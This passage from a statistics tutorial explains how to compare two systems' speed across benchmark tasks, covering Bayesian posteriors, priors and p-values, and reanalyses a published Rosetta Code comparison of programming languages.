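The likelihood needs an assumption about how results vary between tasks. The usual one is that each log speedup comes from a normal distribution with mean μ, the true average, and standard deviation σ, which measures how much A's advantage varies from task to task. If the tasks are independent, the likelihood is the product of eight normal densities, which simplifies to

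likelihood ∝ σ⁻⁸ × exp(−[0.32 + 8(μ − 0.20)²] / 2σ²),

where 0.32 is the sum of the squared deviations of the eight values from their mean.

The standard reference prior for this problem spreads probability evenly over μ and over the logarithm of σ, which multiplies the likelihood by 1/σ. Only μ matters for the question, so the analyst integrates over all values of σ. The result is

posterior density of μ ∝ 1 / [0.32 + 8(μ − 0.20)²]⁴.

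The density is highest at μ = 0.20, where the bracket is 0.32. At μ = 0 the bracket is twice as large, 0.64, so the density is 1/16 of its peak.

This curve is a Student *t* distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, centred on the sample mean and scaled by the standard error. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, gives the general formula. Here the eight values have a standard deviation of 0.214, so the standard error is 0.214/√8 = 0.0756. Zero lies 0.20/0.0756 = 2.65 standard errors below the centre. The area under the curve above zero is 0.983, which is the probability that A is faster on average. With this prior, that probability equals 1 minus half the p-value of a paired *t*-test. The 95% credible interval for the log speedup runs from 0.02 to 0.38, or from 2% to 46% faster.

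Uncertainty about σ lowers the probability. If the analyst knew that σ was exactly 0.214, the posterior would be normal and the probability would be 0.996.

The assumption of independent tasks matters more. Benavoli and colleagues' formula allows for a correlation ρ between observations, which changes the squared scale of the posterior from *s*²/*n* to *s*² × (1/*n* + ρ/(1 − ρ)), where *s* is the standard deviation of the observed values. They included ρ because cross-validation, a way of testing classifiers, reuses the same training data many times. Benchmark tasks can also resemble each other, as the sixteen sorting tasks in the Rosetta Code data do. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the eight tasks, the probability that A is faster falls from 0.983 to 0.952. The analyst has to choose ρ, because this model gives no way to estimate it from the data.

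### Sampling the posterior by computer

Most models do not have such a simple formula, so software draws a large sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In the basic version, the program starts at some value of μ and proposes a move to another. It compares the posterior densities at the two values, which requires only the prior and the likelihood. If the new density is higher, the program moves. If it is lower, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, and otherwise stays. In the example, the program would accept a proposed move from 0.20 to 0 with probability 1/16. Over many steps, the share of steps in each range of values approaches that range's posterior probability, so the share above zero estimates the probability that A is faster.

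*No Silver Bullets* (2025), a study of how long software work takes, used typical settings. It ran four such chains of 2,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 of each, leaving 4,000 draws. With the eight tasks, about 3,930 of these would be above zero. If the draws were independent, the error from using a finite number of them would be about 0.002, much smaller than the effect of a poor choice of model.

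### Three meanings of "faster"

The probability that A is faster on average is 0.983. The probability that A will be faster on the next task is lower, because even a system with a clear average advantage loses some tasks. A prediction for one new task must include the variation between tasks as well as the uncertainty about μ, so its scale is 0.214 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.227. Zero is 0.88 of these units below 0.20, so the probability that A wins the next task is 0.80.

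If A really is faster on average, the first probability approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows, while the second approaches the share of tasks that A wins. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a medical trial that might estimate an average benefit of 0.25, with confidence limits of only ±0.01, while individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.50. The average benefit is then clear, but the treatment harms 31% of patients. The paper recommends reporting a prediction interval for a new individual alongside the interval for the mean. For the eight tasks, the 95% prediction interval for the log speedup on a new task runs from −0.34 to 0.74, which ranges from B being 1.4 times as fast as A to A being 2.1 times as fast as B.

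"Faster" can also mean that A wins more than half of all such tasks. The analyst can estimate this by counting wins and ignoring the sizes of the differences. If every share of wins from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, *k* wins in *n* tasks give a Beta posterior with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same rule to estimate how often a model answers a question correctly. Six wins in eight tasks give Beta(7, 3), so the probability that A wins more than half of all such tasks is 0.910.

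| Question about A and B | What the analyst calculates | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Is A faster on average? | Share of the posterior for μ above 0 | 0.983 |
| Will A win the next task? | Share of predicted log speedups above 0 | 0.80 |
| Does A win more than half of all such tasks? | Share of the posterior for the win share above 0.5 | 0.910 |

The normal model would also give 0.983 for the last question, because a normal distribution is symmetric and A therefore wins more than half of the tasks exactly when μ is above zero. Counting wins gives a lower figure because it does not use the sizes of the differences, and A's wins averaged 0.30 while its losses averaged only 0.10. But it does not require the differences to be normally distributed.

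When the differences are skewed, the average and the share of wins can favour different systems. In Furia and colleagues' data, F# was about 1.7 times as fast as Haskell on the median shared task. But the mean signed ratio was 0.003 in Haskell's favour, almost a tie, because the tasks that Haskell won cancelled out F#'s advantage.

Papers do not always make clear what their probabilities measure. Benavoli and colleagues describe one of their results as a prediction for the next unseen dataset, but the figure they report is the share of posterior draws in which one outcome, such as "A is better", is more probable than all the others combined. In the example, that figure would be close to 0.983, even though A has a 0.80 chance of winning the next task.

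### The model behind the Rosetta Code reanalysis

Furia and colleagues' model has the same structure, but uses the signed ratio instead of the log speedup. If *d* is the signed ratio observed on one task and *s* is the "real" signed ratio between the two languages, the model is

*d* − *s* ~ Normal(0, σ),

with σ unknown. The prior for *s* covers only the values from −1 to 1. Furia and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of the 28 pairs and repeated the analysis with three priors. They considered a comparison conclusive at the 95% level if at least 95% of the posterior lay on one side of zero. For C and Go, the flat prior gave a posterior mean of −0.473, which makes C about 1.9 times as fast. The model also gave a 95% probability that C is at least 1.56 times as fast.

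Furia and colleagues interpret σ as experimental noise that hides one real speedup. However, the running times are already averages of five runs, so σ mostly reflects real variation between tasks. For example, C's advantage over Go is larger on some tasks than on others. *s* is therefore better interpreted as the average signed ratio over tasks, and each probability as the probability that one language is faster on average.

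The choice of scale hardly matters when the differences are small. Converting the eight log speedups to signed ratios and using the same reference prior again gives a probability of 0.983. But three problems appear when one language is many times faster.

First, a normal distribution has no limits, but a signed ratio must lie between −1 and 1. For C and F#, the observed signed ratios have a median of −0.875 and a mean of −0.693, so most tasks have ratios near −1 and a few have ratios far from it. The published percentiles of the posterior imply that σ is roughly 0.65. With that σ and the posterior mean of −0.667, a normal distribution puts about 30% of tasks below −1, where no signed ratio can fall. That mean corresponds to a speedup of 3, although C was 8 times as fast on the median task.

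The model also drops any task that a language did not finish within the three-minute limit. If C takes 2 seconds and Ruby is still running after 180, C is at least 90 times as fast, but the model does not use this information. A better likelihood would include the probability that the log speedup for that task is at least 4.5 (the natural logarithm of 90).

Finally, separate models can produce inconsistent rankings. With the flat prior, the posterior means put F# slightly ahead of Python, Python slightly ahead of Haskell, and Haskell slightly ahead of F#. All three differences are close to zero and inconclusive, so the study makes no contradictory claims, but nothing in the method prevents them. One reason is that each pair has its own set of shared tasks. The other is the signed ratio itself, which can produce a circle even when all the systems attempt the same tasks, as in this invented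 example:

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 100 s |
| 2 | 100 s | 1 s | 10 s |
| 3 | 10 s | 100 s | 1 s |

A is ten times as fast as B on two tasks, and B is a hundred times as fast as A on the other. The signed ratios have sizes 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99, so the average favours A by (0.90 + 0.90 − 0.99)/3 = 0.27. The same calculation favours B over C and C over A, which forms a circle. The average log speedup is zero for all three pairs. Average log speedups over the same tasks cannot form a circle, because the log speedup of A over C is the sum of those of A over B and B over C.

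### Alternative likelihoods

The choice of model can change the results considerably, as an earlier analysis of the same running times shows. Furia (2016), in *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering*, used an unbounded ratio, the longer time divided by the shorter, with a sign to indicate which language was faster. Both the prior and the spread of the likelihood came from another collection of programs, the Computer Language Benchmarks Game. Haskell came out about 2.5 times as fast as Go, with a 95% credible interval of 2.4 to 2.5. In the 2018 analysis, Go was about 1.8 times as fast as Haskell with the flat prior, and 1.3 times as fast with a prior based on the same outside benchmark. For C against F#, the estimated speedup was 73 in the earlier analysis and about 3 in the later one. The earlier intervals are probably too narrow, because the spread came from outside data and disagreement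 among the Rosetta Code tasks could not widen them.

Log speedups avoid the limits at −1 and 1 and the inconsistency on shared tasks, but they are more sensitive to extreme results. Suppose that A was a hundred times as fast as B on the first of the eight tasks, so that its log speedup was 4.61 instead of 0.45. A's record is now better, yet the probability that it is faster falls:

| Method | Original eight tasks | With one hundredfold win |
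|---|---|---|
| Normal model, log speedups | 0.983 | 0.880 |
| Normal model, signed ratios | 0.983 | 0.959 |
| Bayesian signed-rank test | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Share of wins, uniform prior | 0.910 | 0.910 |

The extreme value raises the mean from 0.20 to 0.72 but raises the standard error more, from 0.076 to 0.559. The normal model is symmetric, so one enormous win implies that enormous losses are also likely. Deleting the task would raise the probability to 0.962, so A's best result counts as evidence against A. The signed ratio limits this effect because a hundredfold win counts as only 0.99.

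One remedy is to replace the normal distribution with a Student *t* distribution, whose heavier tails allow for occasional extreme tasks. The model then estimates μ mostly from the other seven tasks. The degrees of freedom set how heavy the tails are. Benavoli and colleagues use this distribution for differences between datasets and estimate the degrees of freedom from the data. They found that the results depended somewhat on the prior for this parameter, and eight tasks provide very little information about it. Heavier tails are also the wrong choice if hundredfold wins are common, because the average should then include them in full.

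The Bayesian signed-rank test, which Benavoli and colleagues recommend, assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It works as follows:

1. Assign random weights that add up to 1 to the observed differences, and to one invented difference of zero that serves as the prior.
2. Calculate the probability that two tasks drawn according to these weights have a combined difference in A's favour.
3. Repeat many times (Benavoli and colleagues used 150,000 repetitions) and report the share of repetitions in which A is the more probable winner.

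Unlike the Wilcoxon test, this test does not require the differences to be symmetric. The hundredfold win doesn't change the result, because the test uses only the sign of each combined difference. Its weakness on small benchmarks is that it gives weight only to values already observed. In the example, no new task can go worse for A than −0.15, which partly explains why the test gives a more confident result than the normal model.

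Ties can be especially misleading. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) considers the Bayesian sign test, a simpler related test that counts only wins, losses and ties. If the invented observation is a tie, one win and seven ties give a probability of 1 that the winner is better. This rarely matters for running times, but two systems often get the same result on most tasks in pass-or-fail tests of AI models.

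### Checking whether the model fits

An analyst can find many of these problems by simulating data from the model. Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021), in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, recommend starting with a simple model and checking it in three steps. First, data simulated from the prior and the likelihood should agree with what experts know (plausibility). Second, the sampling software must fit the model accurately (workability). Third, the model must be able to reproduce the main features of the real data (adequacy). If a model fails a check, the analyst adds detail and starts again.

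For the adequacy check in a speed comparison, the analyst could draw a pair of values for μ and σ from the posterior, simulate a result for each task, and repeat this a few thousand times. The analyst then compares the simulated benchmarks with the real one on features such as the largest win, the largest loss and the number of wins. In the comparison of C and F#, the normal model puts about 30% of signed ratios below −1, which is impossible. Even with only 11 to 14 shared tasks, such a model has only about a 1% chance of producing no impossible values, so the check would reject it.

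The eight-task example passes the check. A normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.214 would on average produce 6.6 wins in eight tasks, a largest log speedup of about 0.50 and a smallest of about −0.10. The observed values were 6, 0.45 and −0.15. However, eight tasks are too few to rule out many other distributions, including ones with much heavier tails. When several models pass, the analyst can calculate the probability under each and report how much the results differ.

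## Why the two analyses of the same 28 pairs disagree

Furia and colleagues found more differences with their Bayesian analysis than with their uncorrected Wilcoxon tests. At the 95% level, the Wilcoxon tests gave 17 pairs and the posterior probabilities with a uniform prior gave 19. At the 99% level, the counts were 12 and 15. They reported that the Bayesian analysis confirmed every significant difference and added others. They considered this a distinct advantage, writing that "we could draw more conclusions from the same data".

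The posterior probabilities confirm all 12 differences that passed the stricter test at the 95% level, but only 11 of them at the 99% level. The exception is Java's advantage over Python, which has a p-value of 0.007 and a posterior probability a little under 0.99. The 15 pairs at the 99% level also include four that did not pass the test, which are C over F#, C# over Ruby, Go over F# and Go over Haskell.

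The counts differ because the two analyses use different cut-offs and measure different things on each task. A uniform prior adds no data to the tasks that each pair shares, so it provides no extra evidence. The relation between a p-value and a posterior probability helps show how much each difference matters.

### From a one-sided p-value to a posterior probability

The tests so far have been two-sided, so they count extreme results in favour of either system. A one-sided test counts only those in favour of one system, say A. If the test is symmetric and the data favour A, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one.

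Suppose A and B share *n* tasks, and the log speedups have mean *m* and known standard deviation σ. The standard error is *SE* = σ/√*n*. Let Φ(*z*) be the area to the left of *z* under the standard normal curve.

- **The test** assumes that the true average μ is 0. The sample mean then follows a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation *SE*. The one-sided p-value is the area above the observed mean, 1 − Φ(*m*/*SE*).
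- **The posterior** starts from the likelihood of μ, which is proportional to exp(−(*m* − μ)²/2*SE*²). A flat prior multiplies this by a constant, so the posterior is a normal distribution centred on *m* with standard deviation *SE*. The probability that A is not faster is the area below 0, Φ(−*m*/*SE*), which is also 1 − Φ(*m*/*SE*).

The one-sided p-value is the area beyond *m* under a normal curve centred at 0, and the posterior probability that A is slower is the area beyond 0 under the same curve centred at *m*. These areas are equal because the normal curve is symmetric and its height depends only on the distance between *m* and μ. The posterior probability that A is faster is therefore 1 minus the one-sided p-value.

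If σ is unknown, a *t* distribution replaces the normal one in both calculations, provided that the prior is also flat on the logarithm of σ. The eight-task example has a *t* statistic of 2.65 with 7 degrees of freedom, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.033 and a one-sided p-value of 0.017. The probability that A is faster is again one minus the one-sided p-value, or 0.983. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, extend the match between p-values and posterior probabilities to two-sided tests by defining a "two-sided posterior probability", which is twice the smaller of the two posterior areas. Here it is 0.033, the same as the two-sided p-value.

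The same relationship appears in AI evaluations. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) compared two question-answering systems that scored 72.4% and 68.9% on 2,376 questions. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.0037. A Bayesian model with uniform priors on the two accuracies gave a probability of 0.996 that the first system was better.

### Where the two numbers part

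The prior does not have to be flat everywhere for the two analyses to agree. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023) describes Leonard Savage's condition that the prior should vary by at most a few per cent within five standard errors of the estimate, and should never be enormously larger outside that range. For the eight tasks, the range runs from −0.18 to 0.58 on the log scale, or from B being 1.2 times as fast to A being 1.8 times as fast. A prior that changes noticeably over that range gives a different answer from the test.

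The direction of the change is predictable for many priors. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, considered every prior that is symmetric around zero and peaks there. For normal data with a known spread, they proved that under any of these priors the probability that A is not faster is at least the one-sided p-value, and that it approaches the p-value only as the prior becomes flat. The flat prior therefore gives the most confident answer among priors of this shape. A symmetric prior with a peak far from zero on each side can give an even more confident one.

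The result also requires data without heavy tails. For a single observation of 2 from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, the one-sided p-value is 0.148, but a uniform prior from about −4 to 4 gives a posterior probability of 0.119 that the true value is zero or less. A flat prior over all values still reproduces the p-value, but it is no longer the most confident choice.

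For counts of wins, the p-value and the posterior probability match only approximately. If A wins six of eight tasks, the one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.145, while the uniform prior gives a 0.090 probability that A does not win more than half of all such tasks. The p-value includes the full probability of exactly six wins, which raises it. Shi and Yin compared the two numbers for randomly chosen counts from 20, 50, 100 and 500 observations and found that the gap shrank as the sample grew.

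P-values and posterior probabilities no longer match if the prior gives some probability to the two systems being exactly equal. In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, in the same journal issue, James Berger and Thomas Sellke (1987) gave equality a prior probability of one half. They showed that when the two-sided p-value is 0.05, the posterior probability of equality is at least 0.30 for any prior on nonzero differences that is symmetric about zero and decreases away from it. With one common choice of prior, this probability was 0.37 for 10 observations and 0.52 for 50.

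Suppose the prior gives exact equality a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over log speedups from −1 to 1. With the data from the eight tasks, the posterior probabilities are then 0.39 for equality, 0.60 for A being faster and 0.01 for B being faster. If the systems do differ, the probability that A is faster is still 0.983.

Whether the prior should reserve probability for equality depends on the systems being compared. Casella and Berger objected that placing half of the prior on a single point biases the analysis towards that point, and that most experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better, not whether it differs. Berger and Sellke had already argued that the point represents a small range around zero. The difference between C and Python is very unlikely to fall in that range, but the difference between two versions of one compiler, or between an AI agent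 before and after a small change to its instructions, could easily do so.

Furia and colleagues warn that frequentist statistics are not in general Bayesian statistics with a uniform prior, and that the intervals coincide only in simple cases such as the mean of a normal distribution. Their comparison of languages is nearly such a case, because the model has a normal likelihood, a flat prior on the scale and no spike at zero in the prior on the effect. For most pairs, the posterior probability should therefore be close to what a one-sided paired *t*-test on the signed ratios would give. The main exception is a pair such as C and F#, where the uniform prior ends at −1 and cuts off part of the posterior.

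### The cut-offs

Furia and colleagues required a posterior probability of 0.95 for a conclusive comparison, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.05 and a two-sided p-value of 0.10. Their Wilcoxon tests were two-sided with a limit of 0.05, which corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.975. The Bayesian rule therefore accepted weaker evidence than the tests did, although both carried the label "95%".

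Their paper uses the stricter Bayesian rule elsewhere, in a reanalysis of a debugging experiment. There they call an effect significant if the central 95% interval excludes zero. That interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so the probability that the effect has the estimated sign must be at least 0.975.

The published mean, 95% point and 99% point of each posterior are enough to estimate the counts at other cut-offs, if the posteriors are roughly normal or *t*-shaped. The next table compares the two analyses at equivalent levels. The Bayesian counts of 19 and 15 are published, and the others are estimates.

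| Two-sided p-value below | Equivalent probability | Pairs by Wilcoxon test | Pairs by posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 12 | 13 or 14 |

The study compared counts from different rows, 17 with 19 and 12 with 15. Within a row, the counts differ by at most two pairs. Raising the Bayesian cut-off from 0.95 to 0.975 removes C# over Haskell (probability about 0.96) but not C# over F# (about 0.98), so the cut-off accounts for only one of the two extra pairs.

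An analyst could justify a cut-off of 0.95 by assuming that no two languages are exactly equal. Only one direction can then be wrong for each pair, and a one-sided limit of 0.05 keeps the risk of claiming it at 5% or less. The two-sided test splits its 5% risk between the two directions because it guards against a claim in either direction when the languages are equal. The frequentist rule that matches the 0.95 cut-off is a two-sided limit of 0.10, which also finds 19 pairs.

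The same ambiguity can make a Bayesian rule stricter than its description. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues also asked whether their better system was ahead by more than one percentage point with a probability of at least 0.95. They concluded that the data did not support this claim because the 95% interval for the gain started at 0.0094, just below 0.01. But that interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so it lies entirely above 0.01 only if the probability of a gain above one point is at least 0.975. From their figures, that probability is about 0.97, which is enough for the claim as they worded it.

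### Seconds and ratios

With equivalent cut-offs of 0.10 for p-values and 0.95 for posterior probabilities, each analysis finds a difference in 19 of the 28 pairs. Both include the 17 pairs with p-values below 0.05. The other two are Java over Haskell and Python over Ruby in the tests, and C# over F# and C# over Haskell in the posterior probabilities.

| Faster over slower | Wilcoxon p-value | Speedup on the median task | Speedup from the mean signed ratio | Probability of being faster |
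|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java over Haskell | 0.064 | 2.3 | 1.3 | below 0.95 |
| Python over Ruby | 0.090 | 1.2 | 1.2 | below 0.95 |
| C# over Haskell | 0.142 | 2.9 | 1.5 | about 0.96 |
| C# over F# | 0.182 | 1.8 | 1.6 | about 0.98 |

The two analyses probably disagree on these four pairs because they measure different things. The Wilcoxon test ranked differences in seconds, so slow tasks counted most, while the Bayesian model averaged signed ratios, which do not depend on how long a task takes.

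Invented running times for the eight-task example show how much this can matter. Suppose A takes one second on each of the six tasks it wins and a minute on each of the two it loses, with the log speedups unchanged. A then wins the six tasks by less than 0.6 seconds each and loses the other two by about 8 and 3 seconds. The two losses now have the highest ranks, and the Wilcoxon p-value on the running times is above 0.7, although the probability that A is faster on average is still 0.983.

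A few slow tasks that F# completed faster than C# could have the same effect on that pair, which shares at most 14 tasks. The effect could also go the other way for Java and Haskell. If Java saved the most time on slow tasks, ranking by seconds would favour it, while averaging the ratios would also give weight to quick tasks that Haskell won by a wide margin. Java was 2.3 times as fast on the median task, but the mean signed ratio corresponds to a speedup of only 1.3, so Haskell must have won some tasks by a wide margin.

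Even when every method uses log speedups, different tests give different p-values. The table applies three of them to the eight tasks, each with the Bayesian method that uses the same information:

| Test | Two-sided p-value | 1 minus half the p-value | Bayesian counterpart | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired *t*-test | 0.033 | 0.983 | Normal model, flat prior | 0.983 |
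| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.055 | 0.973 | Bayesian signed-rank test | 0.99 |
| Sign test | 0.289 | 0.855 | Share of wins, uniform prior | 0.910 |

The Wilcoxon test is not significant on these 28 pairs, while the Bayesian normal model gives a probability of 0.983. Replacing the first with the second introduces the assumption of normally distributed differences as well as Bayesian statistics. The paired *t*-test makes the same assumption without being Bayesian, and it is significant on the same data, so the disagreement doesn't by itself show that the Bayesian method is more sensitive.

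A cleaner comparison of the 28 pairs would run paired *t*-tests and flat-prior models on the same log speedups, with equivalent cut-offs. The two lists of differences would then have to be identical. Any further disagreement would come from a more informative prior, a better likelihood or a model that estimates all the languages together, which are the parts of a Bayesian analysis that can add something to the tests.

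### No correction on the Bayesian side

The count of 19 also isn't corrected for the number of comparisons, so it is most naturally compared with the 17 pairs that are significant without correction, not the 15 left by Benjamini-Hochberg or the 7 left by Bonferroni. Furia and colleagues hold that multiple testing is generally not an issue in Bayesian analysis, but each of their 28 models uses only the data for its own pair. With a flat prior, the posterior probability for Go and Ruby is therefore the same whether the study covers two languages or eight.

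The link gives the error rate of such a rule. If none of the languages differed, each pair would have a 5% chance of a probability above 0.95 in favour of one language and a 5% chance of one in favour of the other. Over 28 pairs, the rule would make 2.8 false claims on average, twice the 1.4 expected from the uncorrected two-sided tests.

The Bonferroni limit of 0.0018 for a two-sided p-value corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.9991. By extrapolation from the published percentiles, about 8 to 12 of the 28 pairs would reach that probability, compared with 7 that pass the corrected tests. This estimate is rough because it depends on the far tails of the posteriors, but it suggests that most of the gap between 7 and 19 pairs comes from the correction. The cut-off explains some of the rest, and the choice between seconds and ratios explains a few pairs.

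### What each number means

For the eight tasks, the p-value of 0.033 measures how unusual the data would be if A and B were equally fast. The posterior probability of 0.983 measures how likely it is that the system with the better average is in fact faster, given the normal model and the flat prior. Either number can be calculated from the other with simple arithmetic.

Many researchers misread the p-value. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues surveyed 55 researchers in natural language processing, of whom 86% were fairly to completely confident that they could interpret p-values. One question described a classifier that improved from 38% to 45%, significant at the 0.01 level. The most common answer was that a repeat of the experiment would have a 99% chance of favouring the better classifier. The correct answer was that a margin of 7 points would have a probability of at most 0.01 if the two classifiers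 were equally good.

Readers make a related mistake with large p-values. Benavoli and colleagues found a p-value of 0.622 for two classifiers on the medical dataset audiology, and they note that readers tend to take such a value as a 62.2% probability that the classifiers perform equally well. In the language study, the p-value of 0.929 for F# and Haskell means that the test found almost no evidence about which one is faster, not that they are 93% likely to be equally fast.

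Readers of the flat-prior posterior can make a subtler error by treating the probability that A is faster as the probability that a difference exists. The flat prior gives exact equality zero probability, so the analysis assumes a difference and estimates only its direction. For this reason, *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value* (Marsman and Wagenmakers, 2017) describes p-values as Bayesian tests of direction, suitable only when the null hypothesis is known to be false. Similarly, according to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, the statistician Harold Jeffreys accepted the tail area as the probability that an estimated difference has the wrong sign, provided there was no question of the difference being zero.

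It is usually easier to tell which of two systems is better, assuming they differ, than to tell whether they differ at all. Wagenmakers and Gronau, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part VI*, give the example of a father who lost a board game to his son Theo by five games to two. They treat the better player's chance of winning a game as equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The score is then about six times as probable if Theo is the better player than if his father is, but only 1.3 times as probable as if they are equally skilled. The result is therefore fair evidence about who is better, if either is, but very weak evidence about whether they differ in skill.

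Neither the p-value nor the posterior probability measures the size of a difference. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on the hepatitis dataset, where almost all of the differences in accuracy were smaller than one percentage point. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the results and 0.048 with all 100. The matching posterior probability would rise from about 0.96 to 0.976, although the practical difference between the classifiers would be no larger.

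The posterior probability that A has the higher true average is 0.983, but the probability that A would have the higher average again in a repeat on eight new tasks is about 0.95 under the same model. The second probability is lower because the repeat has its own sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty about the true average. Researchers who want to know whether their result would replicate should report the second probability instead.

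## Choosing the prior and testing how much it matters

With a flat prior, the posterior probability matches the result of a one-sided test. Other priors can raise or lower that probability, sometimes enough to favour the other system. How much it changes depends on the prior's centre and on its width relative to the uncertainty in the data.

### How a prior changes the probability

Suppose a benchmark gives an estimated log speedup *d* with standard error *s*, and the prior for the true log speedup is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*. Multiplying the two normal curves gives a third one, whose mean is

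(*d*/*s*² + *m*/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

and whose standard deviation is *st*/√(*s*² + *t*²). The mean is an average of the data and the prior, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation. For a centred prior *m* is 0, and the probability that A is faster is

Φ((*d*/*s*) × *t*/√(*s*² + *t*²)).

A flat prior gives Φ(*d*/*s*), so a centred prior multiplies *d*/*s* by a factor between 0 and 1.

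For example, suppose A and B share nine tasks, the log speedups average 0.20, and their standard deviation is known to be 0.30. The standard error is then 0.30/√9 = 0.10. A prior of width *t* carries as much weight as 0.30²/*t*² tasks, which gives the third column of the table.

| Prior | Centre and width | Worth in tasks | Estimated speedup | Probability that A is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none | 0 | 1.22 | 0.977 |
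| Centred, wide | 0, 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.21 | 0.975 |
| Centred, narrow | 0, 0.1 | 9 | 1.11 | 0.921 |
| Centred, very narrow | 0, 0.05 | 36 | 1.04 | 0.814 |
| Shifted towards A | +0.20, 0.1 | 9 | 1.22 | 0.998 |
| Shifted towards B | −0.20, 0.1 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

When the data favour A, a centred prior pulls the estimate towards equality and lowers the probability that A is better, but it never makes B the favourite. A shifted prior can make B the favourite if it favours B strongly enough. Here, the shifted prior that favours A leaves the estimate at 1.22 and makes it more certain, as if nine more tasks had given the same average. The shifted prior that favours B exactly cancels the data, which moves the estimate to equality.

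The prior's width matters only relative to the standard error. When *t* is five times *s*, the factor is 0.98 and the prior hardly changes anything. Adding tasks has the same effect as widening the prior. With 36 tasks and the same average, *s* falls to 0.05, and the centred prior of width 0.1 gives a probability above 0.999 instead of 0.921.

These figures apply when the spread between tasks is known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the nine tasks, the flat prior gives 0.960 instead of 0.977.

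### A uniform prior is not neutral

A uniform prior still makes assumptions, because a prior that is uniform on one scale can be uneven on another. For example, the signed ratio has size 0.5 when one system is twice as fast as the other, so a uniform prior on the signed ratio from −1 to 1 puts half of its probability on speedups above 2 in either direction.

On the log scale, the same "uniform" prior is centred on equality and falls away on both sides. The probability that the log speedup is larger than *x* in either direction is e⁻ˣ. By contrast, a prior that is uniform on the log scale favours large speedups. The table shows how much probability several priors give to large differences in either direction.

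| Prior | Above 2× | Above 10× | Above 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the signed ratio | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Uniform on the log speedup, up to 100× | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Normal on the log speedup, width 5 | 89% | 65% | 36% |
| Normal on the log speedup, width 1 | 49% | 2% | about 0% |
| Normal on the log speedup, width 0.5 | 17% | about 0% | about 0% |

The normal prior of width 5, which someone might pick because it seems vague, gives a 36% chance that one system is more than a hundred times as fast as the other. That is absurd for two versions of a compiler. The plausibility check in Furia and colleagues' 2021 guidelines would expose this problem. For a benchmark, the analyst can draw speedups from the prior and ask whether someone who knows the systems would find them believable. The guidelines' own example is a model of adult height, in which the prior for the average is centred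 on 170 cm with a standard deviation of 50 cm. Averages drawn from it mostly fall between 72 and 268 cm, so the prior is very generous but still excludes heights of several metres.

An unreasonably wide prior does little harm when the question is only which system is faster. In the nine-task example, the uniform prior on the signed ratio gives a probability of 0.973, compared with 0.977 for a flat prior on the log speedup. A wide prior does far more harm when it also gives some probability to exact equality. For the eight tasks used earlier, a prior that put half its probability on equality and spread the other half over log speedups from −1 to 1 gave equality a posterior probability of 0.39. Spreading that half from −5 to 5 instead raises the posterior probability to 0.76 on the same data. The wider prior puts most of that half on speedups that the data rule out, which makes equality more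 probable by comparison.

### Three priors for the programming languages

The 2018 reanalysis of the Rosetta Code data used three priors for the real signed ratio. Two of them drew on the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, in which volunteers write and improve programs for fixed tasks.

- The uniform prior gave every signed ratio the same probability.
- The centred prior was a normal distribution around 0. Its standard deviation was the largest signed ratio, ignoring sign, that the two languages had in the Benchmarks Game.
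- The shifted prior was a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the two languages' signed ratios in the Benchmarks Game.

At the 95% level, the uniform prior gave 19 conclusive comparisons out of 28, the centred prior 18 and the shifted prior 22. At the 99% level, the counts were 15, 14 and 18. Only five pairs change status at the 95% level. The table gives the faster language and the speedup corresponding to the posterior mean.

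| Pair | Uniform prior | Centred prior | Shifted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| C#–Haskell | C# 1.5×, conclusive | C# 1.4× | Haskell 1.1× |
| F#–Ruby | F# 1.03× | F# 1.02× | F# 3.6×, conclusive |
| Haskell–Ruby | Haskell 1.1× | Haskell 1.1× | Haskell 9.7×, conclusive |
| Go–Java | Go 1.2× | Go 1.2× | Go 1.2×, conclusive |
| Python–Ruby | Python 1.2× | Python 1.2× | Python 1.2×, conclusive |

Both priors make C#–Haskell inconclusive, though it was barely conclusive to begin with. The shifted prior also makes the other four pairs conclusive. For Go–Java and Python–Ruby, it hardly moves the estimate but narrows the posterior just enough for 95% of it to lie on one side of zero. For F#–Ruby and Haskell–Ruby, the estimate itself comes almost entirely from the Benchmarks Game.

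The researchers looked closely at four pairs that had been inconclusive in the significance tests:

- **C# and F#.** C# was faster with at least 95% probability under all three priors, by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.6. The researchers concluded that the data outweigh the prior here.
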